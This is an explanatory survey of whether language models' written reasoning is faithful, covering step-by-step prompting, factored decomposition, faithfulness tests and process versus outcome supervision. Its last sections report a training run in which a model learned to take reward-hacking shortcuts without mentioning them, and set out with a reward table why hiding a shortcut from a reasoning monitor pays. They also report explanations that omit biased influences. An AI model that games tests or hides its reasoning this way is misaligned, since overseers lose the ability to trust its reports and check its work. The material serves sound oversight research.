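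The opposite can happen too. Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to add 36 and 59 without carrying the 1. Suppose a prompt made it write out the school method, and changing the written carry changed its answer. The written step would then be load-bearing, but only because of the prompt. It would say nothing about how the model adds when it answers at once. Researchers who want to know about that have to test the direct answer itself. (Other tests cut a chain of thought short or add a misleading hint to the question, and they face the same limit.)

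Jia and Mu also found that they could predict fairly well from Gemma's hidden states whether an error would spread, but changing those states along the same directions rarely changed the outcome. Adding a single direction had no measurable effect, and the strongest combination of eight directions changed the outcome in only 14 of 57 cases in which an error had spread. By contrast, He and colleagues could make models start writing steps with one change at one token. Making a model write steps seems to be much easier than controlling how much it relies on them.

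### When steps make the answer worse

Written steps help most with mathematics and formal logic. Pan and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 benchmarks in which step-by-step prompting helped a lot on such problems but helped little, or even hurt, elsewhere. Another team found that it substantially lowered models' accuracy on tasks that people also do worse at when they deliberate, such as certain trick riddles. In a block-stacking planning task, worked examples helped only when they closely resembled the new problem, and the benefit soon disappeared as the problems became more complex.

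These results count against the idea that a step-by-step prompt just brings out the model's existing reasoning. If the written steps only recorded what the model does anyway, asking for them shouldn't make its answers worse. In these cases, the model must be doing something different when asked for steps.

Some of the apparent harm from step-by-step prompting probably comes from a limit on reply length. He and colleagues also tested their six models on GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions, and all six did worse with the step-by-step prompt than with the direct one. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, fell from 41.9% to 19.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing. He and colleagues suggest that these questions depend little on multi-step reasoning. But Llama's replies averaged 495 tokens, and those of Qwen3-4B averaged 510 with almost no variation, which strongly suggests that a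 limit of about 512 tokens cut off many replies before they reached an answer. If so, the fall in accuracy reveals little about the reasoning. The same limit may also have lowered the Qwen models' step-by-step scores on GSM8K, making the activated feature look better by comparison.

Another result from the same study is harder to explain by a limit on length. On the logic task from BIG-Bench Hard, Gemma 3 4B answered 59.6% of questions correctly with the direct prompt and 50.0% with the step-by-step prompt. Combining the step-by-step prompt with the activated feature raised accuracy to 80.8%, and the average reply was only slightly longer. The task was therefore well suited to written steps, and the model could take them successfully, but the ordinary request for steps had made it take them badly.

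This is a reason not to treat "with steps" as a single condition. The same model produced two kinds of written reasoning, and their scores differed by 31 points. A researcher who tried only the ordinary prompt might have concluded that the model couldn't do the task step by step.

### Models that already choose their own steps

Most of these comparisons are between a direct answer and a written solution. A reasoning model, however, already writes a chain of thought without being asked. The argument from complexity theory therefore doesn't distinguish between working with and without an imposed decomposition, because both allow as much serial work as the model has room to write. Imposing a decomposition on such a model replaces one written procedure with another.

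Asking for steps can even reduce what the model can compute. If a prompt tells a reasoning model to answer the cup problem in exactly three short steps, however long the list of instructions is, the steps add only a fixed amount of depth, so the original limit returns. A model that is free to write a new row after every instruction doesn't have this problem. A decomposition into a fixed number of short parts avoids the limit only if the problem doesn't grow, as with the two hops of the Dallas question.

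Reasoning models may also be less likely to follow a wrong step. Jia and Mu repeated their test with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Errors spread in 5.1% of its continuations on GSM8K, 2.7% on MMLU and 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard. The rates for Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary model of similar size, were 12.4%, 62.8% and 65.5%. Jia and Mu think training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs led the model to routinely check its work.

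That explanation is plausible, but the corrupted steps came from the solution the model writes after it has finished thinking, when it has probably already reached its answer. If its earlier thinking was still in its input, it could have taken the answer from there. The low rates are therefore weak evidence about how much the answer depends on the thinking itself. The order also differed from that of the other models, with errors spreading least on MMLU. This is partly because Jia and Mu kept only solutions with at least four steps, which excluded many easy questions.

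Steps from outside can help a reasoning model. When Furuya and Tanimura gave Qwen3-4B, in thinking mode, more of each solution by DeepSeek-R1, it solved more problems. But those steps contained information the model might not have found itself, including most of the reasoning that leads to the answer. A list of subquestions contains much less information. It divides the problem, but the model still has to find the answers.

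Even one subquestion can steer a reasoning model towards the wrong problem. Asking Qwen3.8-27B what the director could see made its steps more often about the wrong block, although the model still chose and wrote those steps itself.

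## Does answering subquestions in separate contexts make the reasoning more faithful?

When a model writes a chain of thought, the original question stays in its input, so the model can settle on an answer early and write steps that lead to it. Factored decomposition makes this harder by putting each subquestion in a separate context, a new input that doesn't contain the original question. When the model sees only a subquestion, it can't tailor its reply to support a particular answer to the original question.

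### Could Scooby Doo fit in a kangaroo's pouch?

In 2023, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues tested this method in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. They illustrate it with the question of whether Scooby Doo, a cartoon dog, could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. A program around the model carries out these stages:

1. The program shows the model the original question and asks for a list of subquestions, which can refer to one another's answers. For example, the model might ask what kind of animal Scooby Doo is, how big an average kangaroo pouch is, and how big the animal in the first answer is.
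2. The program sends each subquestion that doesn't depend on another to a new context. One run of the model replies that Scooby Doo is a Great Dane. Another replies that a pouch is about 12 inches deep and 8 inches wide.
3. The program shows these answers to the model that wrote the list, which updates the remaining subquestions. The last one now asks how big an average Great Dane is, and a further run replies that it stands 32 to 36 inches tall and weighs 120 to 200 pounds. The program repeats the second and third stages until the model signals that it has enough information.
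4. The program shows the model the original question again, together with every subquestion and its answer, and asks for a final answer. The model answers no.

The model writes the subquestions, but people wrote the instructions and the 14 worked examples that show it what a good subquestion looks like, so people imposed the form of the decomposition but not its content.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared answering subquestions in separate contexts with a method that uses the same format in a single context. In the single-context method, the model answers each subquestion before writing the next, and the original question stays in the context throughout. Comparing the two helps show whether the subquestions or the separate contexts are responsible for any improvement.

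### Why separate the contexts?

Ought uses the word "recipe" for a program that describes how to divide a task into subtasks, which it wants to be small and mostly independent. It keeps the larger context out of each step to help ensure that the written reasoning is complete and causes the answer.

The run that estimates the size of the pouch may work out other things in its hidden states, but those states are discarded when the run ends, and only the text of its reply reaches the next step. A person who reads the transcript therefore sees everything that the steps communicated. In an ordinary chain of thought, the model can still draw on its hidden states from the original question while writing every later step.

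This is faithfulness by construction, because it comes from how the program passes information between steps and doesn't depend on the model describing itself accurately. The guarantee doesn't extend to what happens within a step, and it is weaker at the beginning and end of the procedure, where the model sees the original question.

### Cutting, corrupting and biasing

Researchers have no true record of a model's reasoning to compare with what it writes, so they test for properties that faithful reasoning should have. Radhakrishnan and colleagues adapted two tests from Lanham and colleagues (2023). Both involve altering the written reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

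In the truncation test, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each step, starting with no steps at all, and make the model answer immediately. They record how often this answer differs from the one it gives after the full reasoning. The score is roughly the average percentage of answers that differ, taken over the whole length of the reasoning. Suppose a three-step solution has 30% different answers with no steps, 20% after one step, 10% after two and none after all three. Averaging across the three intervals gives:

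(25 + 15 + 5) / 3 = 15

A higher score means that the model needs more of its reasoning to reach the final answer.

The corruption test works much like the continuation test that Jia and Mu used on Gemma. The same model, in another context, puts a mistake into one step, and the score is the percentage of answers that change.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) instead left the reasoning alone and biased the prompt. For example, the user might say they think a particular wrong option is correct. If the model then chooses that option more often but never mentions the user's opinion, its reasoning has left out something that influenced the answer. In a subtler version, the correct option in every worked example is A.

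### The 2023 results

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested one model, which had the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and is now several generations old. They used 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 from each of four datasets. The HotpotQA questions were all yes-or-no, such as whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. StrategyQA questions require reasoning steps that the wording only implies, OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions.

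The first column of figures is for answering directly after seeing worked examples.

| | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.7% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Truncation score | – | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by corruption | – | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer (points) | 16.6 | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

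Factored decomposition did best on all three tests of faithfulness. It was 4.2 points less accurate than chain of thought, but more accurate than answering directly.

These scores are relative, and even with factored decomposition, about two-thirds of answers stayed the same after Radhakrishnan and colleagues corrupted a step. When A was the correct option in every example, the test didn't clearly separate the methods. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points with a chain of thought and 2.8 with subquestions in one context, and rose by 2.1 with factored decomposition, which they attribute to noise.

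### Isolation helped and the format did not

Writing subquestions was not enough to make reasoning more faithful on every test. Compared with an ordinary chain of thought, the single-context method did clearly better on corruption and barely better on truncation. It did worse when the user suggested a wrong answer, losing 29.1 points while the ordinary chain of thought lost 21.3.

Decomposition in a single context also lost more accuracy than direct answering did. With a wrong suggestion in the prompt, the model got 56.5% of questions right when it wrote subquestions in one context, and 63.1% when it wrote no reasoning. It got 72.6% right with factored decomposition, the highest of any method. Since both decomposition methods use subquestions and answers, the resistance to suggestion must come mostly from answering the subquestions in separate contexts.

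It may seem odd that the single-context method did so much better than a chain of thought on one test and so much worse on another. The two tests examine different parts of this sequence:

suggestion → written steps → answer

Corrupting the steps tests only whether the answer depends on them. Suppose a user says that Scooby Doo would probably fit in the pouch. The model might write that Scooby is a small dog and that pouches are very stretchy, and conclude that he would fit. Replacing "small" with "enormous" would change the answer, so the answer depends on the text. But the false claims came from the user's suggestion, which the text doesn't mention. If a model relies heavily on its written steps, biased steps may distort its answer more. That would explain the results, though the experiment doesn't establish it.

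Radhakrishnan and colleagues rescaled each test and weighted them equally to get an overall score. The single-context method scored between chain of thought and factored decomposition. They don't claim that the tests are equally important, and someone who cared mainly about hidden influences would rank the single-context method last.

The truncation test also counts changes for the worse. Suppose the model would have answered a question correctly without written reasoning, but a bad answer to a subquestion leads it to a wrong final answer. That final answer depended on the reasoning, so the truncation score goes up. Factored decomposition was the least accurate of the methods with written reasoning, so some of its higher score may reflect poorer reasoning steps.

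### When the model notices the mistake

The corruption test may also change how the model uses its reasoning. Kang, Musker and colleagues studied this in *Schrödinger's CoT* (2026) by having GPT-OSS-20B, a small open reasoning model from OpenAI, add three-digit numbers in written steps. To add 204 and 443, for instance, it would write that 204 + 400 is 604, 604 + 40 is 644 and 644 + 3 is 647.

They changed a digit in one of these steps and checked whether the next number changed to match. For the middle addition, it did in only 21.1% of cases, which suggests that the model mostly doesn't use what it has written.

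Kang and colleagues suspected that the model was detecting the error and avoiding the faulty text. They therefore repeated the test but forced the model to use attention patterns from unaltered runs on other problems. Attention patterns determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. The next number now matched the altered digit in 73.3% of cases, compared with 14.7% when the attention patterns came from other corrupted runs. The usual test apparently greatly underestimates how much the model relies on its written steps when they contain no errors.

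This is a clear case of reactivity, but it comes from one simple task, and most of the other steps showed the effect less strongly. Forcing a model to use attention patterns from another problem is also a drastic intervention. Still, the finding offers another way to explain the 2023 results. A chain of thought usually contains more explanation than a list of short answers, so the model has more to check a suspicious step against. Some of the difference between 9.6% and 33.6% could therefore come from how easily the model spots mistakes. That part would be weak evidence of how much the model relies on each kind of reasoning when nobody has tampered with it.

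### Faithful to which computation?

Even a perfectly faithful transcript of factored decomposition would describe only how the model answers when the question is split into subquestions. If asked directly whether Scooby Doo would fit in a kangaroo's pouch, the model might compare sizes, or it might just associate kangaroo pouches with very small animals.

Factored decomposition was less accurate than chain of thought, which suggests that the two involve different computations. The same model answered some questions correctly with a chain of thought and wrongly with factored decomposition, so the decomposition can't merely be a record of what the model would have done anyway.

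A more recent method can guarantee a high score without making the model's explanations reveal any more of its reasoning. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) first have a model answer a question and explain its answer. A second model deletes from the question everything the explanation didn't credit with influencing the answer. The first model then answers the shortened question in a new context, and the program returns that answer and its explanation.

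Luo and colleagues tried this on multiple-choice questions that contained a hint, such as a user's stated preference for one option. One of their measures is how often the explanation acknowledges the hint when the hint changed the model's answer. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.225 on its own and 1 with the new method. Luo and colleagues prove that the score has to be 1 if the second model works as intended and the first answers consistently, because any hint the explanation didn't mention is no longer in the question. The method therefore raises the score by preventing the model from using hints it didn't mention, without making it more likely to mention them.

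A defender of these methods can reply that this is what oversight requires. A bank that uses a factored system to assess loans needs to know how that system reached its decision. It doesn't need to know how the model would have decided alone if nobody acts on that decision. Similarly, universities that remove names from exam scripts don't need to find out whether an examiner would have favoured certain students, because the examiner no longer has the chance.

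This is a good reply, but it applies only while people use the factored system. The guarantee is gone if the bank finds an ordinary chain of thought more accurate and switches to it. The bank also can't use the factored system's good record as evidence that the model will behave well as an agent that sees the whole problem. Finally, the reply assumes that the readable process determines the answer, and in factored decomposition there are several places where it may not.

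### What isolation leaves open

The model sees the whole question when it chooses the subquestions, so a hidden influence can affect which ones it asks. Luo and colleagues reproduce an example from earlier work in which GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 26-year-old woman and a 54-year-old man for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of trials. With the genders swapped and nothing else changed, it chose the older candidate, now the woman, in 70%. Its explanations never gave gender as a reason. In one, it cited the younger woman's problem-solving skills, and in another, after the swap, it cited the older woman's experience.

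A factored system could make the same biased choice without a single false statement. It could generate a subquestion comparing the candidates' problem-solving when the woman is better at it, and one comparing their experience when she has more. Separate runs could answer each subquestion accurately without being given either candidate's gender. The bias would lie entirely in the choice of subquestions, and a reader would have to compare many transcripts to find it.

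The transcript also doesn't show how the model reached each sub-answer. For example, it includes the claim that a kangaroo's pouch is about 12 inches deep, but not whether the model recalled this from a reliable source, estimated it from the size of a kangaroo or made it up. Smaller subquestions leave less room for hidden reasoning, but answering each one still takes at least one forward pass that nobody can read. If a subquestion mentions someone's gender, that information also enters the isolated run.

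At the end, the model is given the original question together with the sub-answers, and it can ignore any that don't support its answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also found that the sub-answers occasionally supported more than one option and the model chose between them without discussing why. When the user suggested a wrong answer, factored decomposition still lost 9.2 points. The suggestion wouldn't have appeared in the isolated runs unless a subquestion repeated it, so most of this loss presumably came from choosing the subquestions or combining the answers.

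One way to deal with the last stage is to have ordinary software do it instead of the model. In a method Luo and colleagues describe, the model writes its reasoning as a program, in a language such as Python, and the software runs it to get the answer, so no step can be skipped. However, the model still has the full question when it writes the program.

### A test on newer models

Luo and colleagues also built their own version of factored decomposition and tested it on three open models, using 100 questions from a dataset designed to reveal social bias. In one question, two women, one of whom uses a wheelchair, are on a conference panel, and the model has to say which of them knew her material. For each piece of information in a question, the researchers measured how much changing it affected the model's answers and how often the model credited it in its explanations. The score is the correlation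 between these two measures, so it would be 1 if the model credited each piece in proportion to its effect.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Factored decomposition | Removing uncredited information | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.786 | 0.890 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.733 | 0.781 | 0.803 | 0.843 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.622 | 0.717 | 0.819 | 0.801 |

Factored decomposition scored slightly higher than an ordinary prompt for every model, but the differences were well within the margin of uncertainty. A second measure was whether the explanations helped another model predict how the first would answer an altered question. On that measure, factored decomposition was slightly better than an ordinary prompt for the two Qwen models and worse for Gemma.

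The researchers counted 12 pieces of information that affected Qwen3.5-27B's answers much more than its explanations implied. Factored decomposition didn't reduce this number, but deleting uncredited information halved it. This is consistent with the information influencing which subquestions the model asks. Factored decomposition keeps the wheelchair out of the isolated runs, but the wheelchair is still in the model's context when it chooses the subquestions. Deleting the wheelchair from the original question removes it from every stage.

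The 2023 result therefore held up only weakly in this test. But the test wasn't a direct replication, since the two studies used different questions, measures and prompts. In the 2023 study, separate contexts had their largest advantage over a single context when a user suggested a wrong answer, and the social-bias questions contain no such suggestions.

### Do hard problems divide at all?

Answering subquestions in separate contexts assumes that the problem can be split into parts that make sense on their own. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) describes reducing long tasks to short, independently meaningful ones as the fundamental problem for anyone who wants to supervise a system's reasoning and not just its results. A designer can divide the task in advance, or the system can divide it while working, since dividing a task is itself a task. Unlike the other tasks, though, dividing requires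 a view of the whole problem.

Sceptics point out that companies have always tried to divide hard thinking among specialists, and often do it badly. Engineers on a project constantly have to explain things to one another, because the solution to a problem in one part may lie in another. For example, the easiest way to fix a fault in a laser may be to change the software that processes its signal. Someone given only the subquestion "How can we make this laser more stable?" won't suggest that. The right way to divide a problem may become clear only after someone has understood it, when much of the hard work is already done.

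Ought tested a version of the idea on people. Each participant worked on a difficult mathematical programming puzzle for a few minutes, then passed their notes to the next person. According to one participant, people spent most of their time trying to understand the notes and often repeated earlier work. Eventually someone would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle alone.

Defenders of factored cognition reply that copies of an AI model differ from employees in ways that should help. The copies don't compete for promotion. Designers can work out one good way of sharing information and use it for every copy, instead of training each new person. They can also run far more copies than any organisation has staff, and give each one longer than a few minutes.

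These are real advantages, but they don't all address the sceptics' point. A copy that knows only about the laser is no more likely to think of the software than an engineer who knows only about the laser, however well-meaning both are. Adding copies may not help either, since coordination is usually harder in large organisations than in small ones. Sceptics add that a persuasive mistake can spread through a large hierarchy because the copies at each level pass on the answers that sound best. Better ways of sharing information would address the problem most directly, but they would make each copy less isolated by giving it more context.

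### A million moves without a mistake

The best evidence for extreme factoring comes from a puzzle with a known solution. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. At the time, the success rate of leading models working alone fell to zero beyond five or six disks. A model that gets 1% of moves wrong will make its first mistake after about 100 moves on average.

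Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate run of a model, which received only the information needed for that move. For every move, the program kept taking votes from new runs until one answer was *k* votes ahead of all others. It also discarded replies that showed signs of trouble, such as the wrong format, because a run that makes one kind of mistake is more likely to make another. If each vote is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes go to the same alternative, the chance of choosing the right move is:

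pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With *p* = 0.99 and a lead of three votes, the program would choose the wrong move about once in 970,000 moves. The chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves correctly would be about 34%, or about 99% with a lead of four votes. These figures assume that runs make mistakes independently. In practice, the system completed the puzzle without an error, using fairly small models that were not trained to reason at length.

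Isolation matters here because it helps the program correct errors, which has little to do with faithfulness. Each run handles one small, well-defined problem, so the program can compare many attempts at it and filter out mistakes by voting. It couldn't do this with a single long chain of thought, because two correct attempts might have no steps in common.

But the result doesn't resolve the sceptics' objections. Meyerson and colleagues assume that someone has already defined the steps, and say that finding good decompositions automatically is an open problem. The Tower of Hanoi has a known algorithm, and all the information a run needs about the previous moves fits in a short description of the pegs.

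Much earlier experiments by EleutherAI, a research group, showed the same contrast in GPT-3 between carrying out a known decomposition and finding one. The model correctly evaluated 66% of simple nested expressions, such as (9 × 2 + 7) × 1 − 1, when it wrote out one operation at a time, and 15% when it answered directly. In a harder task, it evaluated functions defined in terms of other functions, using separate queries to divide each problem and combine the results. This factoring raised accuracy from 2.8% to 22% for the simplest functions, but errors accumulated quickly, and accuracy was only 0.9% with two more levels of nesting. On mathematical word problems, where the model first had to work out which calculations to do, it scored barely above the 20% expected from guessing, even with worked solutions in the prompt. GPT-3 is long out of date and current models make far fewer errors per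 step, but the distinction still applies.

Dividing a problem badly can be worse than not dividing it. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when a model splits a task in a way that doesn't fit it, each later step compounds the mistake. One remedy it proposes is to replace the model's free reasoning with a template for the subtasks. The more control this gives people over the steps, the less the steps reveal about how the model would have approached the task on its own.

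### Separate contexts in today's agents

Developers now routinely use separate contexts, mostly for practical reasons. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), a main agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 divides programming work into small tasks and gives each to a subagent, a separate model run that starts with a clean context. The study's reasons are that models do better on small, clearly specified problems, that an early mistake can't build up in a subagent's context, and that several subagents can work at once.

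The main agent has the same role as the model that wrote the subquestions about Scooby Doo. It sees the whole task, decides what to tell each subagent and interprets the results, so the same hidden influences can enter at those points. Its instructions also tend to be much longer than a subquestion. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) explains that subagents don't see the main context, so the main agent often has to repeat relevant information to them. This is a mild form of the sceptics' communication problem, and each repeated detail could also bias the subagent.

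Isolation may also change how a model tackles a subproblem. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) tested models, including Qwen3.5-27B, on the same difficult mathematics and science problems presented alone, with a second, unrelated problem, or after a conversation about other problems. The models wrote less reasoning when the prompt contained other material.

This gives developers who want good answers a reason to isolate subproblems, but it also means that isolated answers can mislead researchers who want to know how a model handles a step within a larger task. A model that reasons carefully about the size of a Great Dane when asked only that may reason much less carefully about it in the middle of a longer problem.

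## Does training a model on human-approved steps make it reason by them?

Unlike a prompt or a separate context, training can make imposed steps part of how a model answers even when the prompt doesn't mention them. But most training methods reward the text of the steps, and a model can write good steps without using them the way a reader would expect.

### One sum, graded three ways

Suppose a customer buys 4 pens at £3 each and a notebook for £5, and pays with a £20 note. A teacher finds the change in three steps: 4 × 3 = 12, 12 + 5 = 17 and 20 − 17 = 3.

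Outcome supervision grades only the final answer, while process supervision grades the steps. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, used a simple version of each:

outcome reward = 1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0

process reward = steps that match the teacher's solution / all steps written

Human graders can grade steps without a reference solution. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes a common procedure in which they look for the first serious error, meaning a step that is wrong or that rules out a correct answer unless the solver revises it. They mark the steps before it as correct and the rest as incorrect.

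The table shows all three methods applied to four solutions, assuming that the program compares the result of each step with the teacher's results in any order.

| Solution | Outcome reward | Steps matching the teacher's | Steps before the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 3 = 12, 12 + 5 = 17, 20 − 17 = 3 | 1 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| 4 × 3 = 11, 11 + 5 = 17, 20 − 17 = 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0/3 |
| 4 × 3 = 12, 12 + 5 = 17, 20 − 17 = 4 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
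| 20 − 5 = 15, 4 × 3 = 12, 15 − 12 = 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 3/3 |

In the second solution, two mistakes cancel out, so the outcome reward penalizes neither. The last solution is valid, but it loses a third of the matching reward because it subtracts the notebook first. A matching reward therefore pushes a model towards one decomposition, whereas a human grader may accept any valid one. None of these rewards depends on the model's hidden states.

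### What the early experiments measured

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, a set of primary-school math problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often the written reasoning contained an error (trace error). Outcome feedback was enough to get few wrong answers, and it needed fewer labels. Process feedback, or something that approximated it, helped to get few errors in the reasoning.

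The next year, Lightman and colleagues applied process supervision to harder mathematics in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Human experts graded individual steps of model-written solutions, producing PRM800K, a dataset of roughly 800,000 labels. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes these labels as high-quality but slow and expensive to collect. Lightman and colleagues used them to train a process reward model, a second model that grades steps. It recognised good solutions better than a model trained on final answers alone.

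Both studies measured whether the written steps were correct, not whether they matched the model's internal computation. If Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote out the school method for 36 + 59, its trace error would be zero, even though it doesn't seem to carry the 1 when it computes the sum.

Training that rewards the steps doesn't always even make them more correct. Palandye and colleagues trained a very small model (0.5 billion parameters) on GSM8K with several different rewards. They measured accuracy on 1,319 questions and examined the reasoning on 45.

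| Training reward | Correct answers | Share of reasoning judged valid | Share of steps matching the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 0.60 | 0.84 |

Rewarding only the steps gave the most correct answers and the least valid reasoning. The paper's abstract says that this reward improved the validity of the steps, but its own results point the other way. The model trained on steps alone wrote much longer solutions than the reference ones, sometimes repeating a step or contradicting itself. With 45 questions and such a small model, these differences may not hold elsewhere. (The untrained model's 33.1% is also a poor baseline, because it had to answer directly, so part of the improvement may come from writing steps at all.)

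### The case for supervising the process

Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought argued for step-level supervision in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. Ought expected it to improve reasoning in the short run and to be better for alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

The argument for process feedback is strongest where nobody can check the result. A government that asks for a thirty-year plan, for example, can't wait thirty years to grade it. Uesato and colleagues similarly recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback in most other cases. They add that the steps may matter for their own sake in teaching.

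A single model that writes a chain of thought doesn't separate its steps the way Ought's factored systems do. Training it on approved steps gives people readable text, but they still have to find out whether the answer depends on that text in the way it appears to.

### Why developers returned to rewarding answers

Human labels are expensive, so researchers looked for ways to produce them automatically. *MM-PRM* describes one method, Monte Carlo estimation, in which a model completes a partial solution many times. If most of the completions reach the right answer, the last step of the partial solution gets a high score. The score measures how often the model succeeds after that step, not whether the step is correct. A model can often recover from a wrong step, as Gemma 2 9B usually did when researchers corrupted its solutions to GSM8K problems.

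A model trained directly on a learned grader's scores can also learn to exploit the grader's faults without reasoning any better. *VeriGate* (2026) describes this problem for process reward models, which learn from imperfect labels and have systematic faults. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the same objection and proposes replacing the learned grader with mechanical checks on each step. These checks are easier to write for a program than for an argument in ordinary language.

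In 2025, DeepSeek reported trouble with step rewards, and the success of its R1 model made outcome rewards the more popular choice. In March of that year, *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proved that, under certain assumptions about the data, learning from outcomes is not fundamentally harder than learning from steps. This also weakened the case for paying for step labels.

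Their proof uses the fact that totals contain information about their parts. If bread and milk cost £3, bread and eggs £4, and milk and eggs £5, then the bread must cost £1, the milk £2 and the eggs £3. Similarly, an algorithm can estimate step rewards from the total rewards of many solutions that share steps. The error in the estimated total reward is at most roughly proportional to:

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / N)

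H is the number of steps in a solution, N the number of graded solutions, and M the number of reward functions the algorithm considers. C measures how well the graded solutions cover the steps that the trained model will take, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Quadrupling the number of graded solutions halves this limit on the error. Doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many graded solutions to keep the limit the same, so "not fundamentally harder" can still mean needing a lot of data.

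The theorem is about earning a high total reward. When a grader checks only the final answer, the step rewards that add up to that grade needn't match a person's view of which steps are valid. Jia and colleagues therefore give good reason to doubt that accuracy requires step labels, but no reason to expect a model trained without them to write readable or faithful steps.

### Learning to check steps from answers alone

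Outcome rewards can still teach a model something about steps. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to grade other models' solutions. One solution evaluates 0 raised to an enormous power, but it reverses the rule that any positive integer raised to the power 0 is 1, and answers 1. The grading model reasoned about the solution, labelled each step and then judged whether the final answer was correct. The reward depended only on that final judgement.

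A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 nevertheless became much better at finding the first wrong step. Its score on ProcessBench, which tests this ability, rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. A model trained on the human labels in PRM800K scored 56.5, but it started from an older model, so the comparison isn't a fair test of the labels.

Fan and colleagues also proved when this should work. Measured in bits, the information that the grading model's written reasoning contains about the steps is at least:

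uncertainty about the verdict before reasoning − uncertainty due to wrong verdicts − uncertainty about the verdict once the steps are known

Suppose half of the solutions are correct and the model can't tell which before it reasons, so it starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. If its verdicts are wrong 10% of the time, those errors account for about 0.47 bits, and if the steps completely determine the verdict, the last term is zero. The reasoning must then contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps. But if a shortcut leaves only 0.4 bits of uncertainty before the model reasons, the lower limit falls below zero, and the reasoning may contain no information about the steps.

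So outcome training encourages a model to work through steps only when it can't get the answer more directly. The proof also has the same limitation as probes, because text can contain information about the steps that the model doesn't use for its verdict. The benefit was smaller where the steps didn't determine the outcome as clearly. On tasks where AI agents act over several turns, the same model improved only from 43.7% to 49.1% at finding the first mistake.

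### A penalty on the written reasoning

In October 2026, Google published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacks applied to a model's chain of thought by mistake. Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any production model.

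During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model mentioned hacking about as often throughout. This comparison is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning text caused the change.

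A simple calculation shows why a penalty can have this effect. Suppose a model has to write a program that passes some tests. An honest attempt passes 60% of the time, while a shortcut, such as code that recognises the tests and prints the expected results, always passes. Training gives 1 point for passing and deducts 0.5 if the model's reasoning mentions the shortcut.

| What the model does | Average reward |
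|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.6 |
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 0.5 |
| Takes the shortcut silently | 1.0 |

Without the penalty, open and silent shortcuts both earn 1 point, so hiding a shortcut doesn't increase the reward. With the penalty, honest work scores higher than an open shortcut, as the designer intended, but a silent shortcut scores higher than both. The penalty changes what the model writes about the shortcut but doesn't remove the advantage of taking it.

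This works only if the model can take the shortcut without writing about it. If the model needs to plan a complicated shortcut in text, removing the plan also makes the shortcut less likely to succeed. The penalty might then reduce hacking for a while, but it would also reward any change that moved more of the planning into the model's hidden states or into vaguer language.

Going by Google's figures, vaguer language, or at least less discussion, seems to have been a large part of the change. If there were 100 shortcuts at the start, the model would mention 89 of them. If the number of shortcuts then grew by 26%, as the signs of hacking did, there would be 126 at the end, and the model would mention 80. Mentions of shortcuts would fall by only about 10%, whereas the hacking terms fell by 61%. The two measures may not be directly comparable, but a monitor that searched for particular words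 could have missed far more than one that read the reasoning carefully.

Some developers avoid rewarding the reasoning text for this reason. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a project that used reinforcement learning to discourage deceptive behaviour. During reinforcement learning, the team rewarded only the model's actions, to avoid teaching it to trick whatever was grading its reasoning. But the team had already trained the model to imitate examples of reasoning, and the speaker acknowledges that this also puts some pressure on the text.

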